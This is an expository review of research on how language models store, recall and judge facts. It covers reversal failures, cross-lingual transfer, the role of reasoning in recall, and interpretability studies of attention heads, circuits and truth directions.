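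When a model writes "Hay" before the answer, the word appears in the same form as in training, and every layer can use it in the next run. The looped model gets a similar benefit by sending its intermediate result back through the same weights. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8 per cent of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions correctly, close to its score on single facts.

Reasoning in written steps doesn't remove a reversal failure in one of those steps, because the model still has to produce each step. If a model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can't write "Tom Cruise" as a step toward answering a question about her son's career.

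## How deployed models recall facts across directions, languages and question types

The companies that build the largest language models don't publish their training text, so outside researchers can't be sure which forms of a fact a model has read. They can still ask the model about the same fact in many ways and compare the answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,150 facts and 13 models. A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (a lost key).

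### Ten questions about each fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One page describes Love and Money, a Scottish band whose founding members included the bassist Bobby Paterson. The page mentions the band before Paterson, so a forward question names the band and asks for its bassist, while a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model gets the paragraph, cut off just before Paterson's name, and either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist. Four more are open questions without the paragraph, two forward and two reverse, each in a wording close to Wikipedia's and in a conversational one. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those. Each model answered every question eight times, and it passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The definitions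 are:

encoded = the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions

known = the model passes all four open questions

The researchers tested encoding with reasoning turned off, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it had not stored. They tested knowledge both with and without reasoning. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
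|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent even with it. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and failed to recall also rose. Rare facts were also mostly encoded but often not recalled. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the most visited.

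Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from how the terms are defined. If a model had a 93 per cent chance of passing either kind of question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99.5 per cent of the time but all four open questions only 75 per cent of the time. Results on questions about the same fact are probably correlated, so the real effect is likely to be smaller, but the "encoded" and "known" percentages are still not directly comparable.

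The comparison between directions doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same standard to both. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. For 40 to 50 per cent of the unknown facts, the larger models failed only the reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues count all of these as recall failures, but the encoding questions run only from the band to the bassist. A model that had stored only a one-way link from Love and Money to Paterson would pass the encoding test and fail the reverse questions. This would count as a recall failure even though the model had never stored the reverse link. Failures on forward questions are better evidence that the model has stored a fact it fails to recall, since it produced the same answer from the same starting point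 when given the paragraph. Even then, the paragraph may have helped it guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that context wouldn't give away.

GPT-5 scored 74 per cent on reverse questions, far above the near-zero scores in most of the fine-tuning experiments, but this doesn't show that it can reverse facts. The researchers defined each fact's direction by the order in which a single Wikipedia paragraph named the entities. Other texts, such as a page about Paterson or a concert review, may well name him first, so GPT-5 may have seen the fact in both directions during training.

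The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing the Wikipedia-like and conversational versions and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests. The tests compare overall success, so they could miss cases in which one wording helps with some facts and hurts with others. Still, the result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that small models trained on facts in varied wordings could answer new forward questions about those facts but not reverse ones.

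### Recognising an answer that the model can't produce

In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always recall it. In a Google Research post also titled *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) call the reversal curse "a recall problem."

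But a multiple-choice question gives the model the very entity that it failed to produce. Asked which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, a model might see the options Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. It can take each band, retrieve its founders and check them for Paterson. With A for the band and B for the bassist, the two formats need different links:

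open reverse question: B → A

multiple choice: A₁ → B₁, A₂ → B₂, A₃ → B₃, A₄ → B₄, then choose the option whose B matches the question

The second procedure uses only forward links, so a model with no reverse link at all could follow it.

An earlier experiment with controlled training text supports this reading. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on facts about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues, giving the name first for some and the description first for others. They asked for the missing half both as an open question and as multiple choice. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. An open answer's score is the percentage of the correct answer's words it contains, and guessing in multiple choice would score 25.

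| Taught order | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The second row shows the same pattern as WikiProfile, the benchmark of Calderon and colleagues. The models could hardly ever produce the name, but usually recognised it. The models in the last row reliably produced the name from the description in open questions, but scored at chance when choosing it from four options. Recognition apparently depends on the link from name to description, which the models in the second row had and these lacked. Familiarity with the pair can't explain the difference, because each name appeared alongside its description in both groups.

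Lin and colleagues also asked some of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When the question gave a description and the options were names, 71 to 97 per cent of those facts began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was called Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose Pendleton. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three didn't help. Practice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

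The researchers take the success in the second row as a sign that models understand that the name and the description are equivalent, and attribute the failures to a bias towards starting from names. The bias is well supported, but it can also explain the success without that understanding, because a model can work forward from each name. GPT-5 may still have reverse links, but a multiple-choice test can't reveal whether it does.

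### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It also helped with single-step facts, which don't obviously require reasoning. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. These models also gave the right answer more consistently over repeated attempts, so the gain doesn't come just from trying a wider range of answers. Consistency fell in most of the Gemma models, which were prompted but not trained to reason.

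In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated what reasoning contributes by turning it on and off in three models. They used two sets of 1,000 difficult questions, most or all of them single-step. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA Verified questions, the rate nearly doubled. Reasoning didn't help more on multi-step questions than on simple ones.

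Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from additional computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, extra filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens. Because the filler contains no facts, this is unusually clear evidence that a model can store a usable fact but fail to retrieve it with its normal amount of computation.

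The rest comes mostly from related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning off. With the first nine kings in the prompt, the model named the tenth correctly, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh. Across both sets of questions, facts worked considerably better than filler. Listing the kings resembles GPT-4's use of Bible verse numbers, since in both cases the model reaches a fact by following an order that is common in text.

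The method is less accurate when the intermediate facts are wrong. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71.1 per cent of the runs whose intermediate facts were all correct, and in 32.2 per cent of those with at least one error. Some of this gap arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained between runs on the same question. Keeping only runs that recalled facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't reason in the way that best helps recall unless prompted to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning can improve how they reason for recall.

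Gekhman and colleagues note that models often list candidate answers while they reason. This would turn a reverse question into a multiple-choice one. A model that can't go from Paterson to his band can list some Scottish bands of the 1980s and check the members of each. This would work even if the model had no reverse link, but neither group of researchers tested whether it is how reasoning closes the gap between directions. The extra computation might equally help the model reach a reverse link that it does have.

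### Facts learned in one language

A question in another language leaves the direction of a fact alone and changes nearly all the words. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that models had probably read in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them, and translated each question into the other 11. For example, German speakers widely know that Tobias Meister dubs Brad Pitt, but only the German Wikipedia had an article about Meister. Goldman and colleagues define a transfer score as

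transfer = questions answered correctly in both languages / questions answered correctly in the source language

The best models of early 2025 scored 60 to 67 per cent, and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 17 to 40 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was highest from German to Indonesian, at 100 per cent, and lowest from Portuguese to Japanese, at 23.5 per cent. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters, although larger models learned more facts in the source languages.

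Some of the failures were failures of recall, because naming the language to draw on raised the score while revealing very little about the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash transferred 62.3 per cent of the facts without a hint, 70.0 per cent when told the language, and 75.8 per cent when given a title in that language. The title may help because it contains the entity's name in the form the model learned. This fits *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which reports that answers rarely agree across languages when a model fails to match the names of the entities. With the source article in the prompt, the score was 96.0 per cent, so the model had little trouble with the languages.

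Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models can usually use knowledge learned in one language when answering in another. Their example, drawn from a Hindi article, is the question of when Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. Its answers in other languages were spread around 1992. The researchers reason that its guesses would have been unrelated to that year if the model couldn't use its Hindi knowledge in those languages.

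They describe the two languages with one list of scores, z, which ranks the possible answers:

source answer ~ softmax(α_s z)

target answer ~ softmax(α_t z), with α_t no larger than α_s

A smaller α spreads the probability more evenly without changing the ranking. Alternatively, a different answer may rank first in the target language. Taking the most common of many answers separates the two cases. If the correct year, 1992, has a probability of 40 per cent in Hebrew and no other year has more than 10, a single answer is usually wrong, but a vote over many answers will nearly always give 1992. If a different year ranked first, a vote would give that wrong year, and the two languages would agree less.

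Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Combining the answers narrowed the gap between languages. They estimate that the models ranked the possible answers the same way in both languages for about 90 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions and 95 per cent of those in a mixed-language multiple-choice test. The ECLeKTic estimate relies on averaged text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), which may not distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one. A model might also guess an Indian sports organisation's founding date to within a few decades from its name alone.

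The uncontrolled training data are a more serious problem. A fact with no Hebrew article may still have appeared in other Hebrew text. A few mentions could have given the model a second, weaker record of the fact in Hebrew, and a weak record of the right year would also produce answers scattered around that year. The pattern therefore fits either a single record that is harder to retrieve in Hebrew or two records of unequal strength.

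In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian from which they had removed particular facts. They then gave the model Persian sentences with one correct ending and four false ones, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the endings. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of a fact, so anything the model knew about that subject in Persian had to come from English.

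Most of the facts that the model had learned in English failed to transfer to Persian, and facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, did hardly better than chance. Transfer looked much better when the researchers drew the false endings at random from the answers to similar questions than when they used close alternatives, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The model could rule out many random endings by association, without knowing the fact. Scores were also higher when the researchers removed only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, because the remaining Persian text still contained useful information.

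This is the best-controlled evidence of the three, but it comes from a very small model and two languages with different scripts. It shows that training in two languages doesn't by itself make a fact available in both, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 stores facts separately for each language. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises studies of models' internal activity that trace some of the failures to the steps that convert input into representations shared by several languages and convert those representations back into the output language.

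### Rejecting an answer that the model gave itself

In the tests described so far, the model either produces an answer or chooses one. The judging claim is instead about the difference between producing a fact and deciding whether a statement of it is true. *SWORD* (2026) found that models were also inconsistent across languages in rejecting false statements.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten leading models of 2024 and 2025 produce something and then judge it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then tried to answer its own question. In others, it gave examples or properties of a concept and later said whether they were valid. The researchers corrected each rate of agreement, C, for the rate p expected by chance:

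corrected agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was 0.89 when a model had produced a single valid example and 0.60 when it had listed several. On a yes-or-no judgement, 0.60 means the model agreed with itself 80 per cent of the time. For "none of the above", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13.

These tests cover 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule, and deliberately exclude single facts and named entities, so they bear on the judging claim only by analogy. Sampling from a single record is also a simpler explanation for disagreement than separate records. Suppose one record gives Dorvan a 60 per cent probability of being the capital of Quellia and spreads the other 40 per cent over other cities. A model that samples its answers from this record will name another city four times in ten. If it then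 uses the same record to judge that answer, it should reject the answer because Dorvan is more probable.

A model may give an answer a low probability and still accept it as correct. When asked to name a city in France, it has to divide its probability among Paris, Lyon and all the others, but it should accept every one of them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a consistent model as one that accepts exactly the answers it believes valid and gives nonzero probability to exactly those answers. *RankAlign* (2025) argues for comparing production and judgement over the whole set of candidate answers, because the answers a model produces are a biased sample. Under either approach, a single rejected answer is weak evidence of separate records.

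Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one because, as in multiple choice, the question supplies the answer to check. *UQ* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their ability to validate answers to hard questions improves faster than their ability to generate them.

Agreement between a model's answers is not evidence that they are accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for scores on standard benchmarks. If a model uses the same wrong stored fact to produce an answer and to check it, the check will not catch the error.

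### Different storage behind the same answers

Two models trained on text about the band Love and Money could store the link between the band and its bassist, Paterson, in different ways. One could hold a single record of both that is easier to reach from the band's name than from Paterson's. The other could hold two one-way links, with the link from Paterson to the band weaker because fewer sentences trained it. Both models would do better on forward questions than on reverse ones, both could pick out the band from a list, and additional computation might help both to find it. More questions of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which model is which.

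A perfect score on WikiProfile would not show whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. The masked models of Coda-Forno and colleagues answered many reverse questions correctly but seemed to store each direction separately. Distinguishing the two cases would take an intervention, such as changing the link from the band to Paterson and then asking the reverse question again.

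## Tracing how a model retrieves and judges a fact

Researchers can trace the computation inside a model to find out whether it uses the same parts to answer two kinds of question about a fact. The first such studies traced how a model completes a sentence with a fact. More recent ones have also traced how a model judges whether a statement is true.

### The lookup account

In 2020, Geva and colleagues tested their idea that MLP layers act as key-value memories on a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages for a key often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

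The values were harder to interpret. The researchers checked whether each value's top token matched the next word in the training passage that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5 per cent of the time, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but most memories still did not clearly pair a pattern with the word that followed it.

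A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's memories. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a token that no single memory favoured. A fact such as the capital of France is therefore unlikely to have a single memory of its own.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied how an answer gets from the early layers to the end of the prompt. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier positions, a few layers at a time, to find out when information moves. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the effect in earlier layers. Information about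 the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

The researchers then converted the subject's vector into a ranking of tokens to see what it contained. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". By the later layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

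At this stage the vector holds many attributes, and the right one ranked about 1,000th among all tokens, on average, until an attention layer extracted it. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the answer first for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. In 30 to 39 per cent of these extractions by attention, depending on the model, a single head's weights linked the subject to the answer. So attention heads seem to store some facts themselves, whereas earlier work, including the editing method ROME, had focused on the middle MLP layers.

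### What later work changed

These results come from small, old models and from prompts that the models completed correctly. Later work has made it harder to treat the steps as a map of where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in layers other than the ones that tracing identifies.

Backup components also complicate this account. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of a "Hydra effect", in which other attention heads compensate when researchers disable an important one. It also cites a finding that GPT-J and a newer model represent factual relations in a simple linear form only if the subject and answer appeared together often enough in training. The account may therefore fit well-known facts better than rare ones.

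Many researchers now find features with sparse autoencoders, separately trained tools that split a vector into a small number of active features. Some still defend key-value memories as a unit of analysis, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) indicates.

The lookup account explains how a model produces an answer, but a true-or-false question already contains a proposed answer. To judge "The color of a banana is yellow", a model could look up the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", or it could skip the lookup and check whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together.

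### Why an attention head looks at a word

Kamath and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Earlier circuit tracing treated each head's attention as fixed. It could show that a head had carried information from "banana" to a later word, but not why the head had attended to "banana".

Attention depends on a score for each pair of positions. Let x_q be the vector at the position that receives information (the query) and x_k the vector at an earlier position (the key). The score is

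score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a matrix that the head learned in training. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, which splits the score into a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W g_j)

Here a_i is the strength of feature f_i at the query, and b_j is the strength of feature g_j at the key. Suppose a "yellow" feature has strength 2, a "banana" feature has strength 3, and W gives the pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If W gives "red" and "banana" a value of −0.5, the same strengths lower the score by 3. The full formula also has terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features don't capture.

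The score affects how much a head attends to a word, but a separate set of weights determines what the head passes on. Two heads can therefore read the same features of "banana" and write quite different things into the residual stream. To account for this, the researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each link between features in neighbouring layers.

Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation of why a head attended to one word would also cover why it did not attend to the others. The researchers could find such effects only by inspecting the method's results by hand.

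### A yellow banana and a red one

The researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and then the same question with "red". It answered both correctly. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, two groups of attention heads responded directly to the combination of fruit and colour. Concordance heads attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't match. In the concordance heads, pairing banana features with yellow features raised the attention score, and pairing them with red features lowered it. The discordance heads had the opposite pattern. The table shows how the model processes each statement.

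| | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to "banana" | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
| Features they activate | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |
| Features that follow | "Correct answer" | "False statements about equalities" |
| Answer | Yes | No |

In both cases, the signal started from similar features at "banana", many of them common to nouns in general. The cases differed mainly in which attention heads carried the signal.

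To test this explanation, the researchers took the true statement and, in what the heads received from the colour word, weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads was enough to reverse the answer, and scaling up several had a stronger effect.

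Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the number is far too large.

The same heads also helped judge sums. Haiku accepted "18+5=23" and rejected "18+6=23". At "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of five interacted with the features for "5" or "6". Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum before judging it. They describe their conclusions as preliminary and leave open how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

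### Choosing an answer by judging the options

"Correct answer" features also appeared when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked it when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945, and attention heads used it to find which letter the model should give. To confirm this, they suppressed the feature on option B and added it to A or C, which changed the model's response.

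The model's judgement of each option therefore helps to produce its answer, so judging and answering are connected, at least in multiple choice. This fits the earlier explanation that a model could check each option in turn and so recognise a name it can't produce.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the same record when it has to produce "1945" without options. The "correct answer" feature seemed to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question. The researchers couldn't trace these inputs further because the features didn't capture part of the activity. They also labeled features "correct answer" in both the banana and multiple-choice cases, but a shared label doesn't establish that the features are identical.

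### Are the two mechanisms connected?

The banana experiment seems to be the source of a stronger claim in the press. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses different mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm the statement that they are, and that these mechanisms "aren't connected to each other." The article draws on comments that Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper, made to MIT Technology Review, and it questions whether such models are coherent at all.

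The paper supports the first part of this description to some extent. Kamath and colleagues found heads that check whether a colour and a fruit fit together, and they conclude that models have "distinct mechanisms for validating versus computing answers". They base this conclusion partly on similar results from other researchers. Their own evidence against a lookup is that they didn't find one, but it could have been in the activity that their features missed.

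The paper doesn't show that the mechanisms are unconnected. In this case, the researchers traced how Haiku judged a completed statement but not how it completes "The color of a banana is", so they had no second circuit to compare with the first. They also didn't change one mechanism and check whether the other stayed the same.

The main intervention also couldn't have shown whether Haiku has one record of a banana's colour or two, because it changed the colour that the heads received from the statement and left the model's knowledge of bananas unchanged. In either case, Haiku should answer "No" once the heads receive "red" instead of "yellow".

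The lookup account suggests how both tasks could use the same record. Early MLP layers might add "yellow" to the vector at "banana", along with other attributes. To complete a sentence, an extraction head could copy "yellow" from this vector to the last position. To judge a sentence, a concordance head could compare the stated colour with the same vector. The two heads would be distinct, but both would depend on what the MLP layers had stored.

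Another finding in the paper fits this possibility. The matrix W of the concordance heads tended to score matching content positively in general, while the matrix of the discordance heads tended to score it negatively. A head that detects matches could compare "yellow" with a "yellow" already present at "banana", without storing fruit colours itself. But Kamath and colleagues did not test this, and the heads might instead store the link between "yellow" and "banana" in their own weights.

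### Sums that a model can calculate but fails to check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) did trace both tasks, for arithmetic. It gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions, some containing an error, and had the models judge whether each solution was valid. For example, a solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples.

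The researchers identified the connections that mattered most for finding errors. In every model, these included "consistency heads", which compare the result of the equation with the number in the conclusion. This works if only one of the two numbers is wrong. If a solution gives 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the numbers match, and the models usually accepted the solution. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters judged only 12.4 per cent of such cases correctly.

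All four models could give the right sum when completing the equation, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. The check took place in the middle layers, but probes could read the correct sum only in higher ones, so the model had already compared 16 with 16 before it calculated 13. This resembles the two-hop questions that fail because the bridge entity appears too late.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then took the vector from layer 22 of the Qwen model, where the sum was available, and added it to the vector in layer 1. Accuracy on the consistent errors improved by around 81 per cent, and the other models showed a similar trend. The layers that judge the solution could therefore use the sum if they received it early enough.

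In these models, calculating and checking are separate in that the result normally arrives too late for the check to use it, but the two don't rely on incompatible records. Models may handle the colour of bananas differently, since a model probably retrieves a fruit's colour in its early layers but calculates a sum in its later ones. The intervention also doesn't show whether the added vector supplied the correct sum or a more general sign of an error.

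### Directions that track truth

Other researchers have studied the verdict itself rather than the heads that produce it. They give a model true and false statements, record its activity, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. With x for the activity and w for the direction, the simplest test classifies a statement as true if

w · x > c

for some threshold c. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) starts from a method of this kind by Marks and Tegmark, but uses the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers as labels. It treats truth as a cone, the set of all combinations of several directions in which no direction has a negative weight, instead of a single line.

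Negation shows why a single direction may be too simple. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Truth took up two dimensions, one of which depended on whether the statement was affirmative or negated. A simplified model shows how this can mislead a probe. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activity is

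x = t g + t p s

where g and s are perpendicular directions. A probe that sees only affirmative statements will learn the direction g + s, because p is always 1. Its result on any statement is then

(g + s) · x = t(‖g‖² + p‖s‖²)

The two terms add up for affirmative statements, but the second is subtracted from the first for negated ones. If s is as long as g, the probe can't tell true negated statements from false ones, and if s is longer, it gets every negated statement wrong. A probe along g alone would work for both kinds, but a researcher who used only affirmative statements couldn't have found it.

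In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Performance also varied with task difficulty. Even a simple instruction to assess whether a statement was correct changed the directions and how well they transferred. A probe that fails on a new task may therefore have been in the wrong layer, so a single failure is weak evidence of separate representations.

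*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of lying. Some directions worked in every area, some in a few, and some in only one. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the model's activity varies, predicted almost perfectly how well each probe would work in the other's area. Researchers changed the model's behaviour more effectively with the specific directions than with the general ones. Training after pretraining moved the model's representation of sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, further from its representations of other lies.

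These results are evidence against both a single universal truth direction and a complete separation by topic. They provide less evidence about the judging claim, because a truth direction represents the verdict on a statement, not the fact behind it. "Bananas are yellow" and "The capital of France is Paris" may activate the same direction even though they depend on different facts. The model could judge the statement about bananas using the same record it uses to complete sentences about them, or using a second one.

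*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared a single truth axis with a full linear probe, which can use more of a model's activity. The probe's advantage grew with the share of facts that a model couldn't produce. That would make sense if the model used one store of facts for both judging and producing them, or if it had two stores and had learned the same well-known facts in each. Across 14 small models, attention contributed more than the MLP layers at the point where truth was easiest to read, which is consistent with a role for heads like those in Haiku.

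A model can develop a truth signal without being trained to judge statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that was given a subject and its attribute, then a second subject whose attribute it had to predict. The model learned to adjust its confidence in the second attribute according to whether the first was true, which helps prediction when true statements tend to appear together. A position that attends to both a subject and its stated attribute receives information about how well they match, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, turns this into higher or lower confidence. A direction for truth emerged even when the training text contained only true statements.

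### Different circuits for the same computation

If researchers traced how Haiku completes the sentence about bananas and found that the circuit shared few components with the one for judging the sentence, this would look like good evidence of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that kind of inference on a task where they had reason to expect only one mechanism.

The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After a sequence like "A B C D" and some unrelated tokens, the model read "A B C" again and had to produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three extractions for each combination of model and condition gave 75 circuits.

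The extraction method started from all the connections in a model and removed those that had little effect on its output. The resulting circuits differed considerably, mostly because of the extraction itself. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 37 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, while two circuits from the same band shared only 39 per cent. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which of them the method keeps.

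The researchers propose a transfer test to find out whether such differences matter. They began with the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

A value near 1 means the added connections help everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only where the researchers found them. The table shows the results, with gains in percentage points.

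| Model | Connections in the core | Gain on original condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97.0% |

The larger models' circuits looked more specialised, but the added connections worked almost equally well for common and rare tokens. A broader core, made up of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

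The transfer scores may be somewhat too high. In each model, the gain on the original condition equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, yet the paper reports that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. This suggests that the added sets included connections shared by several conditions, which would help with more than one of them.

Other results support the main conclusion without relying on these scores. A circuit from one extraction worked about as well on test data from another extraction of the same band as on its own test data. The researchers also swapped activity between prompts from different bands. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94 per cent of the time, the same rate as for swaps within a band. But these swaps worked best in the later layers, and in two of these models they worked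 best in the last layer, where the activity may largely encode the answer itself.

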